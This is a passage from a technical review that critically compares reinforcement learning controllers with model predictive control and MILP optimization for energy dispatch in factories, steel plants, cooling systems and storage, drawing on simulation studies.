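Researchers usually give three reasons for preferring a learned controller to MPC: it needs no explicit model while it runs, it computes actions quickly, and it can adapt. *Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network*, for instance, presents learning as a simpler alternative that requires neither an accurate model nor a powerful optimizer during operation.

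A trained policy makes decisions quickly, which becomes valuable when a plant has many units, a detailed model and short time steps. The frozen-food factory's single-agent policy has nine inputs, two layers of 350 nodes and five outputs, so each decision takes roughly 127,000 multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. But dispatch decisions are often minutes or an hour apart, which is easily enough time to solve a small optimization problem. In the Portuguese battery study, the optimizer had 96 on/off variables and ran once a day.

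The claim about models is true only after training. Learning by trial and error takes far more experience than a real plant could safely provide. Kohne and colleagues trained for about 1,000 episodes of three days each, or more than eight years of operation, in about 12 hours on a computer. Lademann and colleagues found that all the comparable industrial and building studies they reviewed used a simulation model for training. They say that building and checking a detailed model takes substantial effort, partly because manufacturers often do not reveal how their equipment's local controllers work.

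The model inside MPC has to suit a solver, whereas a reinforcement learning agent only needs to run a simulation and observe the result. The simulation can therefore include nonlinear efficiencies, water temperatures and the logic of local controllers. However, detailed simulations can be slow, and engineers may have to repeat the training many times to find good settings.

Adaptation can mean responding to current conditions or learning from new experience. A trained policy responds to the current price or temperature, as MPC does, but its network usually stays fixed after training, so it does not learn from new experience. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of home heating, lists adaptability among the promises of reinforcement learning but calls its practical use in real homes largely undemonstrated. In a factory, equipment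 gradually loses efficiency, and the site may add a heat pump or change its electricity contract. Each change can require engineers to revise the simulation, search for new training settings and train the controller again.

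## Simulation studies built on factory data

Most of the evidence on learned dispatch in factories comes from one kind of simulation. Researchers fit a computer model of a plant to measurements, then replay recorded demand and prices through it. They run a learned controller and a conventional one on the model over the same weeks and compare the energy bills. Factory data make the demand realistic, including Monday restarts and holidays, but the equipment's response is still simulated. The size of the saving also depends heavily on which conventional controller is chosen for comparison.

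### The frozen-food factory

The frozen-food factory is the best documented case. Franzoso and colleagues had about a year of hourly readings of demand, energy production and fuel use. They modelled each machine by fitting straight lines to its measured fuel use and output. In their model, for example, the engine burns about 0.6 MW of gas whenever it runs, plus 2.2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity it generates.

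The agents trained on the even-numbered weeks, in episodes of ten consecutive days, and the researchers kept the odd-numbered weeks for testing. They compared the three arrangements of agents with the factory's shift schedule and with a MILP solution that had perfect foresight:

| Control strategy | Operating cost (€ million) | Share of possible saving | Gas burned (GWh) | Electricity sold (GWh) |
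|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 4.63 | 0% | 64.1 | 5.80 |
| Independent agents | 4.34 | 85% | 54.2 | 1.96 |
| Single agent | 4.32 | 91% | 53.9 | 1.29 |
| Leader–follower agents | 4.31 | 94% | 55.3 | 1.81 |
| MILP with perfect foresight | 4.29 | 100% | 55.4 | 1.55 |

The third column shows each controller's saving as a share of €0.34 million, the difference in cost between the existing rules and the optimum. For the leader–follower agents, this is 0.32/0.34, or about 94%. The published costs are rounded to the nearest €10,000, so each share could be off by about three percentage points. The leader–follower agents reduced the total bill by 6.9%, out of a possible 7.3%.

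These totals almost certainly include the weeks on which the agents trained, because the leader–follower agents' average cost in the test weeks was €539 an hour, or only about €2.4 million over half a year. The overlap probably makes the result look only slightly better, since the average in the training weeks was almost the same, at €545 an hour. Franzoso and colleagues conclude from this similarity that the agents had learned a general strategy instead of overfitting to the training weeks. But demand and prices also differed between the two sets of weeks, so the gap to MILP in the test weeks alone would have been a better check.

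Alternating weeks are also a fairly easy test, because nearly every test week falls between two training weeks with similar weather, prices and production. Good results show that the agents can handle unseen weeks from the same year as their training data, but a plant operator would need them to work in the following year.

Most of the saving came from burning less gas to make electricity that the site did not need. Compared with the existing rules, the leader–follower agents cut fuel costs by €0.66 million and maintenance costs by €0.08 million, but also reduced electricity sales by €0.44 million. The three small gas turbines and their afterburner account for most of the change. Under the existing rules, the turbines run at full output whenever available, and together with the afterburner they used 18.7 GWh of gas, compared with 10.4 GWh under the agents.

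A rough calculation from the plant's own figures shows why this saves money. A small turbine uses about 3.2 MWh of gas, costing about €226 at €70/MWh, to produce 1 MWh of electricity. It also makes 1 MWh of steam, which saves about €77 of gas in the steam generators, so the electricity costs about €149/MWh before maintenance. Running the turbine saves money when the site would otherwise buy power at €200–250/MWh, but loses money when the site sells the power for about €110/MWh, the average it earned under the existing rules. The loss is larger if nobody needs the steam.

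An engineer could turn this into a rule that switches off the small turbines when the site is exporting electricity. Franzoso and colleagues did not test any improved rules, so it is unknown how much of the €0.32 million such a rule would save. Any automatic controller that responds hourly to demand and solar output starts with a large advantage over the manual shift schedule.

### What the plant model leaves out

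The agents came within 1% of a MILP benchmark that knew the whole year in advance, but that knowledge gave the benchmark no advantage in this plant model. Nothing in the model's equations links one hour to the next, because it has no energy store, start-up cost, minimum runtime or limit on how fast the engine can change its output. Franzoso and colleagues themselves write that the energy system "has no flexibility", because production of each type of energy has to follow demand.

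If $u_t$ stands for the settings of the machines in hour $t$, $d_t$ for demand, $p_t$ for prices and $c$ for the cost of the hour, this means that

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(u_t,d_t,p_t)\;=\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\min_{u_t}\, c(u_t,d_t,p_t)$$

In this model, the minimum annual cost is the sum of the minimum hourly costs, so a program that optimized each hour separately, without any forecast, would also reach €4.29 million. This is an inference from the published equations, because the study does not include such a program. The engine and the afterburner can each be on or off, and zero to three identical turbines can run, so each hour has at most 16 combinations. For each one, finding the best loads is a small linear problem that a computer can solve in a fraction of a second.

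The hourly optimizer would need no information that the agents lack, since they already observe the current hour's demand and prices. In a real plant, neither would know the coming hour's average demand exactly, so both would do slightly worse. The study therefore provides good evidence that this factory could save about 7% by adjusting its machines every hour, but much weaker evidence that it needs reinforcement learning to do so. Adding a large heat store or a realistic cost for starting the engine would make the problem harder and might change the result.

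The model is also a weak test of security of supply, because backup equipment covers every shortfall. This assumption is reasonable for hourly average demand, since the four steam generators alone can meet the highest hourly steam demand. But hourly averages hide short peaks, and the model does not include breakdowns. Franzoso and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that a real installation should begin in an advisory mode, in which the agents only recommend settings to the operators.

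### Prices and demand outside the training range

To see how the agents would cope with new conditions, Franzoso and colleagues changed the prices without retraining them. They multiplied the gas price by 0.6 to 1.4 and the electricity price by 0.2 to 1.8, then compared the agents' costs with a new MILP optimum for each combination:

| Price conditions | Best strategy | Agents' extra cost compared with MILP |
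|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training year | Follow electricity demand | Mostly under 1.5%; 5–8% in one borderline case |
| Fairly expensive electricity, cheap gas | Follow steam demand | Mostly under 3–5% with several agents; about 10% at worst with one |
| Electricity cheap relative to gas | Buy power and leave the engine and turbines off | Over 30% |
| Electricity very expensive relative to gas | Generate power just to sell it | Up to 90% |

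Franzoso and colleagues give little weight to the last two rows. They argue that such prices are currently unrealistic and lie far outside the training data, and that the factory would then need different equipment as well as a different policy. This is a fair point about long-term investment, but a factory cannot replace its engine in a week, and a controller has to run the old one in the meantime. When electricity is cheap, the right decision is simply to switch the engine off. The trained agents evidently did not do this, although a MILP program would have done so as soon as it received the new prices.

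The loss in euros may be smaller than the 90% figure suggests. When exports are very profitable, the revenue offsets much of the fuel bill, so the optimal net cost could be small. A moderate loss would then be a large percentage of that cost.

Changes in demand and solar capacity hurt performance much less. The agents' costs stayed within 3% of the optimum with demand between half and one and a half times its actual level, and solar capacity between zero and double. This is probably because the training data covered a wide range of demand, from busy weekdays to nearly idle weekends. Prices in the data varied far less; the monthly average for gas, for example, stayed between about €60 and €80/MWh. Training on artificially varied prices might therefore make the agents more robust with little extra effort.

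All these tests compare the agents with MILP, not with the existing rules. A controller 30% above the optimum could be better or worse than the shift schedule at the same prices.

### A metal-industry cooling system

Stobert and colleagues tested a controller for the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant on a separate year of data, which is a harder test than alternating weeks. One water circuit cools the production machines, and another supplies colder water from two electric chillers. A third carries the heat from both to six cooling towers, which release it to the outside air. The controller, trained with PPO, could switch the chillers, towers and pumps and adjust the valves of two heat exchangers every two minutes.

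In simulation, the controller's energy costs were 29% lower than under the conventional rules in the year it was trained on, and 15.7% lower in the following year, which was not used in training. Stobert and colleagues describe this as robust generalization. The second saving is substantial, but only a little over half the first. Part of the drop may be due to overfitting, and different weather or production may also have left less to save in the second year. Training a controller on the second year, or estimating the lowest possible cost in it, would help to separate these explanations.

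Several other papers report savings measured on their training data. Judging by this gap, those savings could be nearly twice what the plants would achieve a year later.

### What SHAP shows about the controller

Stobert and colleagues mainly wanted to learn why the controller acts as it does. A neural network has no readable rules, so they used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a particular decision. SHAP applies the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. It treats the network's inputs, such as temperatures and prices, as the players and the network's output as the payout.

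Let $v(S)$ be the network's average output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ inputs in total, forming the set $F$, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ becomes known, and the fraction averages this change over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

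A hypothetical neural network has two inputs, water temperature and electricity price, and on average gives a 20% probability of starting a chiller. Knowing today's temperature alone raises this to 50%, knowing the price alone leaves it at 20%, and knowing both raises it to 60%. The temperature adds 30 points if it is considered first and 40 if second, so its average contribution is 35 points. The price adds 0 points if first and 10 if second, for an average of 5. The two contributions add up to the full rise of 40 points.

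The cooling controller has 36 inputs, and the exact formula would require about 34 billion sets of inputs for each one, so the software estimates the values from a sample. Stobert and colleagues applied the software to one hot September day and focused on one of the two chillers.

The temperature of the water returning from the production machines had the strongest influence on this chiller. Surprisingly, warmer water made the controller less likely to start the chiller. When this water is much warmer than the water arriving from the cooling towers, heat passes easily through the heat exchangers, and the towers can remove it without a chiller. The controller had learned to use this "free cooling" first and to start the chiller when the temperature difference became too small.

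The learned controller also kept the supply water in all three circuits warmer than the old rules did, while staying within the permitted limits. This reduced the amount of cooling, so the pumps, towers and chillers ran less often.

The electricity price, outdoor temperature and humidity had very little influence. This may be correct for the price, because all the main equipment in this system runs on electricity, so a higher price makes every option proportionally more expensive without changing which is cheapest. The price matters only if the plant can shift its consumption to another time, which requires storage or some room in the temperature limits. The temperature of the tower water already reflects much of the weather.

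SHAP shows which inputs influence a decision, but not whether the decision is good. The selected day also came from the training year, and its 40% saving was well above the yearly average. Stobert and colleagues plan to extend the analysis to other days and seasons.

### Changing the old rules instead

If warmer supply water explains much of the saving, an engineer might achieve part of it by changing a few set points in the old rules. It would also be easy to write a rule that uses the cooling towers whenever the temperature difference is large enough. Stobert and colleagues did not include a controller with improved rules like these in their comparison, so the 15.7% saving combines the benefit of better settings with any further benefit from learning.

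The first part could be large, because in the heating plant that Theisinger and colleagues studied, three improved if/else conditions saved nearly as much as full optimization in winter and summer, though much less in spring. A fixed set point in the cooling system has to be safe on the hottest day, so a learned controller could still have an advantage there by raising the temperature when demand is low and lowering it before a limit is at risk.

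A fairer experiment would tune the old rules on the first year, train the network on the same year and compare both on the second. For future work, Stobert and colleagues propose extracting readable rules from the trained network and using those in the plant. If this worked, reinforcement learning would be a design tool, and the factory would keep a controller its staff can read.

### Steel plants and the value of timing

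In steelmaking, when the plant uses electricity matters much more. An electric arc furnace melts scrap in batches, and each batch uses a lot of power. The plant can often delay a batch until electricity is cheaper, as long as it finishes the day's production and the molten steel does not wait too long between stages. The controller here schedules production as well as energy, which is more than dispatch usually includes.

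*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of a Steel Plant* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a plant with two arc furnaces, four refining furnaces and its own wind power that has to process 12 batches in a day. The plant's parameters come from earlier research, the prices from the British wholesale market and the wind data from Belgium, so the simulation is a composite rather than a model of one factory.

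Every 15 minutes, the neural network selects a simple rule for each furnace, such as "take the batch with the shortest processing time" or "wait". The program then applies that rule only to batches that are ready and within their time limits. Shah and colleagues trained the network with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly tests a large population of networks and creates variations of the better ones.

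Electricity for the day cost £29,140 under the learned policy, £27,520 under MILP with full information, and between £44,670 and £49,310 under six fixed rules. The learned policy achieved 91–93% of the saving that MILP made over the fixed rules, depending on the rule. But the fixed rules only determine which batch comes next, regardless of price or wind, and cannot wait for cheaper power. A simple rule that delayed melting when the price was high would have been a more useful comparison.

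Shah and colleagues then added random errors to the price and wind forecasts and calculated the average cost over 500 simulated days. MILP made one schedule from the inaccurate forecasts and kept to it all day. The learned policy received the true price and wind each hour and could adjust. MILP was cheaper in every case, although the hourly information should have favoured the learned policy. With a typical error of 20%, for example, the average cost was £29,650 for MILP and £31,720 for the learned policy when the errors had their largest effect. The learned policy was also more expensive on the worst days.

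The training method made an even larger difference. When Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of policy with PPO, one of the most common algorithms in this field, the average cost was £46,970, about as high as with the fixed rules. The evolutionary search averaged £30,250.

A later study reports that a learned controller can beat MILP. Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch*, simulated a larger steel plant with three production lines and a target of 54 batches a day. They trained on 400 days of price and renewable-energy data and tested on 15 new days:

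| Controller | Average electricity cost per day | Daily production target met |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed production pace | $57,946 | Every day |
| MILP with a three-hour horizon | $39,721 | Every day |
| Learned controller with process rules | $29,423 | Every day |
| Learned controller without these rules | Not given | Never |

Costs under the learned controller were 49.2% lower than at the fixed pace and 25.9% lower than under MILP. Both baselines were at a disadvantage. The fixed pace does not account for prices. The simulated wind and solar plants have a capacity of 800 MW, while the steel plant uses about 220 MW at its peak, so moving production to windy or sunny hours is worth far more here than at most factories.

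The MILP program had forecasts for only the next three hours of a task that lasts a whole day. The learned controller also received three-hour forecasts, but it was trained on complete days and could learn whether waiting for the afternoon was usually worthwhile. Paizulamu and colleagues did not test a full-day MILP schedule, the method that performed best in the other steel study. They also do not report the optimum with perfect foresight, so the share of the possible saving that the controller achieved is unknown.

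The last row of the table shows that reward alone can be a misleading measure of training progress. Without built-in process rules, the controller's reward rose during training while the number of completed batches fell. Starting fewer batches reduced both the electricity bill and the penalties for ruined steel, and these reductions outweighed the penalty for missing the target.

The process rules prevented forbidden actions but did not guarantee the daily target. The controller met the target every day with forecast errors of up to 20%. In the extreme case, with typical errors of 50%, production fell to about 50 batches on a few days.

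### A saving with less production

A lower electricity bill can also result from reduced production in studies that use real plant data. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Tariff-Aware Load Shifting in Energy-Intensive Manufacturing* (Leon-Medina, González Niño and colleagues, 2026) used hourly data from the main electricity meter of a lime plant in Colombia. Its PPO agent could set the plant's consumption in each hour of the shift to between 80% and 125% of its normal level. The aim was to move electricity use from the expensive period between 13:00 and 15:00 to other times.

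Over 30 simulated working days, the median cost fell by about 10%. But on some days the plant missed its minimum production, and its total energy use did not always stay within the allowed tolerance of the normal amount. Part of the saving may therefore come from producing less lime. Leon-Medina and colleagues conclude that an industrial installation would need stricter limits. A fair comparison would count only the days with equal production or subtract the value of the missing lime from the saving.

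The meter also measures only the plant's total power. The agent's design assumes that staff can raise or lower this total as required, although a crusher or conveyor may have only a few workable speeds.

### Storage, heat pumps and hydrogen

An earlier study by Zhu and colleagues (2022) included energy storage, which the frozen-food model lacks. Separate agents ran an industrial park's CHP unit, boilers, heat storage and batteries. Franzoso and colleagues, who cite the study as a forerunner of their own, report that the agents shared a reward to encourage cooperation. Storage makes this cooperation harder to learn, because the battery agent's decisions may affect the others only hours later.

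The steam supply that Pilling and colleagues model also has a heat store. A heat pump raises waste heat to a high temperature, using electricity from a wind turbine or the grid, and hot oil carries the heat to a steam generator. When the wind is strong or electricity is cheap, some of the oil passes through the store and heats it. Later, the store warms the oil on its way back to the heat pump, which then needs less electricity. How the system runs in one hour therefore affects the next hour through the temperature of the store.

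This study also has a particularly suitable benchmark, dynamic programming. Unlike MILP with perfect foresight, it does not use future wind and prices, so it shows roughly what an ideal controller could achieve with the same information as the learned one. Pilling and colleagues report that Q-learning approximates the dynamic programming solution well in a reasonable computing time. However, the plant is a proposed design, and the model assumes constant steam demand and omits heat losses and the pumps' electricity use.

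Other studies have no useful benchmark. *Optimization of Control for a Hybrid Renewable Energy System with Energy Storage* (Kavaliauskas, Milieška and colleagues, 2026) simulates a local energy system with solar, wind and biomass power, a battery, an electrolyser that makes hydrogen from surplus electricity, and a fuel cell that later turns the hydrogen back into electricity. The system supplies homes, public buildings and small businesses, so it is only loosely comparable to a factory.

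All the data cover a single spring day in 48 half-hour steps, and the agents trained on it for 200 episodes. An agent could do well by learning what to do at each time of that day, without learning anything useful for other days. Kavaliauskas and colleagues argue that the day includes many different situations but acknowledge that practical use would require data from several seasons.

The study compared two learning algorithms, DQN and SAC, and found SAC more stable. It left out conventional controllers on the grounds that earlier research had already analysed them extensively. The result therefore shows which algorithm did better on the day tested, but not whether either would outperform a few simple rules.

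### How much of this work has left simulation

None of the seven studies in this section that report results ran its controller on a working plant. Several of the models used real measurements, but every reported saving is the difference between two simulated bills.

Ponse and colleagues found 1,798 papers in a search for reinforcement learning and sustainable energy, and 83% of them dated from 2020 or later. Little of this literature concerns factories. Franzoso and colleagues list 33 earlier studies of deep or ordinary reinforcement learning in energy systems. Most deal with buildings, vehicle charging or small power grids, and only three deal with industrial energy systems.

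These reviews do not give a reliable percentage of controllers that have reached real equipment. Stobert and colleagues write only that such deployments "remain rare" in industrial energy supply. Ponse and colleagues name two areas that need more research before real-world use: safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep the controller within limits while it learns and operates, and offline reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns from past records instead of trying out actions on the plant.

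Ponse and colleagues also call for standard test problems, because researchers use a wide variety of their own. Without standard problems, it is hard to tell whether a 49% saving at a steel plant reflects a better algorithm than a 7% saving at a food factory. The plants, prices and baselines differ, and even a perfect controller could have saved only 7.3% at the food factory.

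## Comparisons with model predictive control and mathematical optimization

When reinforcement learning saves more than a factory's existing control rules, the saving may only reflect how poor those rules were, and model predictive control (MPC) might save as much. An operator who is ready to replace the rules therefore needs to know what reinforcement learning adds beyond MPC. Few studies make this comparison, because it requires building two advanced controllers for the same plant and comparing them fairly.

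### What makes a comparison fair

Comparisons between MPC and learned controllers should give both the same information. MPC usually receives forecasts of demand and prices, while many learned controllers observe only present values. *Towards Sustainable Hydrogen Systems* (2026) compares agents with and without forecasts in a simulated hydrogen supply system. The agent with forecasts planned further ahead, and its profit came close to that of MPC.

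The simulator can favour either method. If it uses the same equations as MPC, then MPC has no modelling error, which is unrealistic. If it is more detailed, the learned controller was trained on exactly the plant used for the test, while MPC relies on an approximation.

Forecasts should contain realistic errors, but they can simply repeat the previous day's values, as in the battery study by Hussain and colleagues.

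Researchers should also put similar effort into tuning each method. They often try dozens of settings for a learned controller, but MPC has settings too, such as its horizon and penalty weights.

Training uses random numbers, so two runs with identical settings can produce very different controllers. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) trained five PPO agents on one small control problem. The agents' average cost was 251, with a standard deviation of 92, while MPC's was 88. A single run could therefore have been badly misleading. Results also depend on test conditions, and *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) averages its results over ten random start times.

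### Two simulated multi-energy systems

*Model-predictive control and reinforcement learning in multi-energy system case studies* (Ceusters, Cantú Rodríguez et al., 2021) compares the two methods on two hypothetical systems in Germany. The simpler system has a CHP unit, a gas boiler, a battery, and wind and solar power. The more complex one adds a heat pump, a backup generator and a heat store, and supplies 100 households. Neither system is a factory, but the equipment is similar to a factory's.

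The MPC program used a linear plant model and planned 72 hours ahead in 15-minute steps. It followed each plan for 24 hours before making a new one. One version was given the true future demand, prices and weather. The other was given forecasts with typical errors of 4–12% for demand, 6–8% for prices and 25–37% for wind and sunshine. The learned controllers received no forecasts.

The scores below cover one simulated year and combine energy cost with a penalty for supplying too much or too little heat. Higher is better:

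| Controller | Simpler system | More complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MPC, perfect foresight | 100% | 100% |
| Linear MPC, realistic forecasts | 98.0% | 88.9% |
| Learned controller, TD3 | 101.5% | 94.6% |
| Learned controller, PPO | 101.3% | 88.1% |
| Random actions | 82.4% | 12.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 88.9% for realistic MPC in the more complex system, but its results table gives 89.9%. TD3 did better than MPC on either figure and PPO did slightly worse, so the advantage of learning in this system depended on the algorithm.

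Random actions scored 82.4% in the simpler system because a separate controller made the boiler supply any missing heat. This limits how much better a good controller can score. TD3's lead of 3.5 points over realistic MPC is a fifth of the gap between random actions and perfect foresight.

The learned controllers also had better information. They observed actual demand and price every 15 minutes, while MPC acted on forecasts up to 24 hours old. Ceusters and colleagues tried re-planning every 15 minutes and found no significant difference. However, they based their forecast errors on typical three-day-ahead accuracy, and a real plant can usually predict the next hour much more accurately.

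The agents needed between 2.3 and 3 years of simulated operation to outperform realistic MPC in the simpler system and about 2 years in the more complex one. TD3 reached 90% of its final performance in the complex system after 15 weeks, but the remaining 10% took much longer. The agents made many unsafe choices while learning, including some that failed to meet the demand for heat.

The trained agents still had difficulty with storage. In the simpler system, TD3 left the battery unused, whereas MPC used it in winter, summer and the season between. Ceusters and colleagues suspect the training settings. The discount factor of 0.9 supports this, because with 15-minute steps a benefit four hours away counts for only 19% of its value. The published list of inputs also omits the charge levels of the battery and heat store, so the agent had no direct way to tell whether they were full or empty.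 Because TD3 made so little use of storage, its good score probably came from running the machines more efficiently at each moment.

### How learning can beat perfect foresight

A score of 101.5% is possible because perfect foresight covers only demand, prices and weather. The MPC program still had an imperfect model of the machines. Let $J(u)$ be the cost of a schedule $u$ in the detailed simulation and $\hat J(u)$ its cost in the linear model, with the true future known in both. MPC chooses

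$$\hat u=\arg\min_u \hat J(u),\qquad\text{but}\qquad J(\hat u)\ \ge\ \min_u J(u)$$

A learned controller can achieve a cost between the two sides of the inequality on the right.

Suppose a site needs 2 MWh of electricity in one hour, which its 4 MW engine can supply by running at half load. The linear model assumes an efficiency of 40% at every load, so it predicts that the engine will burn 5 MWh of gas, costing €200 at €40/MWh. Buying the electricity would cost €220, so MPC runs the engine for a predicted saving of €20. But if the real efficiency at half load is only one-third, the engine burns 6 MWh of gas, which costs €240, or €20 more than buying the electricity. A better forecast would not prevent this mistake, but an agent that has tried both options in a realistic simulation can learn to buy the electricity.

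Nonlinear MPC could include the real efficiency curve. With perfect foresight, an exact model, a long enough horizon and a solver that always found the best schedule, no learned controller could outperform it. In practice, nonlinear problems with on/off decisions are difficult to solve, and a solver may return a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Ceusters and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear MPC performs better and say they chose the linear version to reflect current practice.

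Both versions of MPC used the same linear model, so the gap of 10 or 11 points between them in the complex system came entirely from the forecasts. A better plant model would not remove forecast errors, so nonlinear MPC with the same forecasts might still have performed worse than TD3. The study did not test this.

### Rules, MPC and learning on one industrial system

The comparison by Kohne and colleagues is closer to a factory because it uses demand data from a real production site, with peaks of about 300 kW for heat, 250 kW for electricity and 100 kW for cooling. The smaller of the two simulated plants supplies only heat and electricity. The larger one adds a chiller, a cooling tower, a cold-water store and a heat pump. All three controllers ran on the same 100 days, chosen at random from 2018. The table shows the change compared with fixed temperature rules:

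| | Learning, smaller plant | MPC, smaller plant | Learning, larger plant | MPC, larger plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | −52% | −13% | −6% | −3% |
| Switching cost | −27% | +166% | −30% | +440% |
| Temperature penalties | +78% | −33% | +682% | +293% |
| Total, including penalties | −33% | −8% | +56% | +53% |
| Energy used | −50% | +17% | +38% | −4% |
| CO₂ emissions | −43% | 0% | +31% | +3% |

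In the larger plant, the fixed rules had the lowest total cost by a wide margin, even though they had the highest energy cost. Kohne and colleagues recommend starting with parts of a plant that operate fairly independently, such as the heat supply.

The 52% energy saving in the smaller plant also calls for caution. The factory's demand stayed the same, and boilers and CHP units already turn most of their gas into useful heat and electricity, so better scheduling can hardly explain such a large drop. Each test lasted only 24 hours, and a controller could lower that day's bill by leaving the hot-water store colder than it was at the start. The higher temperature penalties are consistent with this, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for the heat left in the store.

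Because MPC had only a three-hour horizon, the results do not show how learning compares with well-designed MPC.

In the larger plant, the learned controller also repeatedly switched the chiller on and off while the cooling tower that the chiller depends on was not running. The simulator ignored these commands, so training did not penalize them. On real equipment, local controls would have to block them.

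### A district heating network in Italy

*Advanced control techniques for CHP-DH systems* (Mugnini, Ferracuti and colleagues, 2022) simulates the district heating network in the town of Osimo, where a CHP engine and gas boilers supply 1,278 customers through 45 km of pipes. The controllers set the temperature and flow of the water leaving the plant, but do not select which unit runs. The water normally leaves at 95 °C in winter. In mild weather, the controllers can lower this to 85 °C to reduce heat loss to the ground.

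These are the results for two weeks in January. The third row is the difference between the first two:

| | Measured operation | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat supplied (MWh) | 1,413 | 1,297 | 1,351 |
| Heat lost from the pipes (MWh) | 188 | 181 | 176 |
| Heat left for customers (MWh) | 1,225 | 1,116 | 1,175 |
| Gas used (m³) | 218,580 | 205,780 | 211,670 |

MPC reduced gas use by 5.9%, and the learned controller reduced it by 3.2%. Over two weeks in spring, MPC saved 4.8% and the learned controller saved 2.4%. Mugnini and colleagues conclude that MPC is preferable when engineers understand the physics of the plant and must respect hard limits.

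The third row makes this ranking doubtful. Customers should have needed the same amount of heat in each case, but they received 109 MWh less under MPC than in the measurements, and 50 MWh less under the learned controller. Heat stored in the network cannot explain these differences, because the modelled network stores less than 1 MWh per degree.

Part of the difference may arise because the first column comes from a real plant and the other two from a simplified model. The model includes a correction of 1.5 MW for every degree by which the returning water differs from its target temperature. A constant difference of 0.1 °C would add or remove about 50 MWh over two weeks, almost as much as the gap between the two controllers. Much of MPC's advantage may therefore be an artifact of the model.

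The learned controller reduced pipe losses by 6.5%, compared with 3.9% for MPC, because it circulated cooler water at a higher flow rate. This strategy may be less attractive in practice, since the model omits pressure losses and the reward omits pumping costs. But MPC had the advantage of planning with the same model that was used to simulate the network.

### Battery and hydrogen storage

Zebenholzer, Kasper and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Energy Scheduling for Battery and Hydrogen Storage Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a study from TU Wien, simulated a site with wind and solar power, a battery and hydrogen storage. The goal was to exchange as little energy as possible with the grid, measured by

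$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum_t \left(p^{\text{import}}_t+p^{\text{export}}_t\right)}{\sum_t \left|p^{\text{generation}}_t-p^{\text{demand}}_t\right|}$$

A value of 0% means that the stores balance every surplus and shortage. At 100%, the grid handles all of them.

Over one summer week, the exchange was 41.8% with rule-based control, 36.8% with a learned controller and 32.4% with MPC. The learned controller therefore achieved a little over half of MPC's improvement over rule-based control. Without MPC in the comparison, the study would have shown only that the learned controller outperformed rule-based control.

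MPC had a next-day forecast with only small random errors, while the agent observed present generation, demand and storage levels. Their results were similar for the first five days, then diverged when renewable output was high and demand was low. Zebenholzer and colleagues attribute this to the agent's lack of forecasts and propose giving it the same information as MPC in a later study. They describe hydrogen storage as a way to balance fluctuations over a week, so a single test week provides little evidence of how well either method would manage the storage.

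### Predicting whether learning can help

Schulte and colleagues developed a screening test that uses a plant model and measured data to look for cases where MPC would work better than a trained agent, before time is wasted on training.

The test first measures how much the model's errors matter. It simulates ordinary MPC, which ignores disturbances, and an all-knowing version that receives every disturbance in advance. If their costs in simulation $i$ are $c_i^{\text{MPC}}$ and $c_i^{*}$, the average benefit of perfect knowledge over $N$ simulations is

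$$\kappa=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{c_i^{*}}{c_i^{\text{MPC}}}\right)$$

If the cost is 100 under ordinary MPC and 95 under MPC with perfect information, $\kappa$ is 0.05. A value near zero means that better information would hardly help, so MPC is good enough and the test ends.

If $\kappa$ is large, the test checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern that an agent could learn. It compares the measured outputs with the model's predictions and calculates how strongly the errors depend on the plant's state and the control action. Some dependence can appear by chance, so the test repeats the calculation with the errors from each run paired with states and actions from other runs. The result, $\rho$, is zero if the real dependence is no stronger than the mismatched data could produce, and rises towards 1 as the pattern becomes clearer.

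To check the predictions, Schulte and colleagues tuned MPC, PPO and SAC automatically and trained five agents with each learning algorithm. Lower costs are better:

| Control problem | $\kappa$ | $\rho$ | MPC cost | Better algorithm's average cost | Agents that beat MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, random changes in speed | 0.11 | Not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pole on a cart, random changes in all states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
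| Pole on a cart, friction and bumps missing from model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor, inaccurate reaction rates | 0.003 | Not needed | 1,332 | 1,346 | 0 of 5 |
| Small drone, airflow near ground missing from model | 0.04 | Not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |

The test was right in all five cases. Where it predicted no benefit, it took 3 to 10 minutes, 7 to 21 times faster than tuning and training the better agent.

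In the second row, knowing every disturbance in advance would have cut the cost by 88%, but learning could not achieve any of this reduction because the disturbances were random. The same limit applies to perfect-foresight benchmarks in energy studies. However large the gap between MPC with real forecasts and MPC with perfect foresight, a learned controller might close it only if the forecast errors follow a pattern.

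The chemical reactor is the closest of the five to an energy network because it responds slowly. MPC had time to correct each deviation, so inaccurate reaction rates in its model did little harm. Large water stores might give MPC similar time in an energy network.

None of the five problems is an energy network. Preparing the model for the test also took more than two hours for a system with ten measured outputs, and an industrial network can have dozens. The test checks only whether the model is good enough, not whether MPC can solve it in time, so it could rule out learning for a plant with an accurate model but too many on/off decisions, where a fast neural network might be useful.

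### Combining MPC and learning

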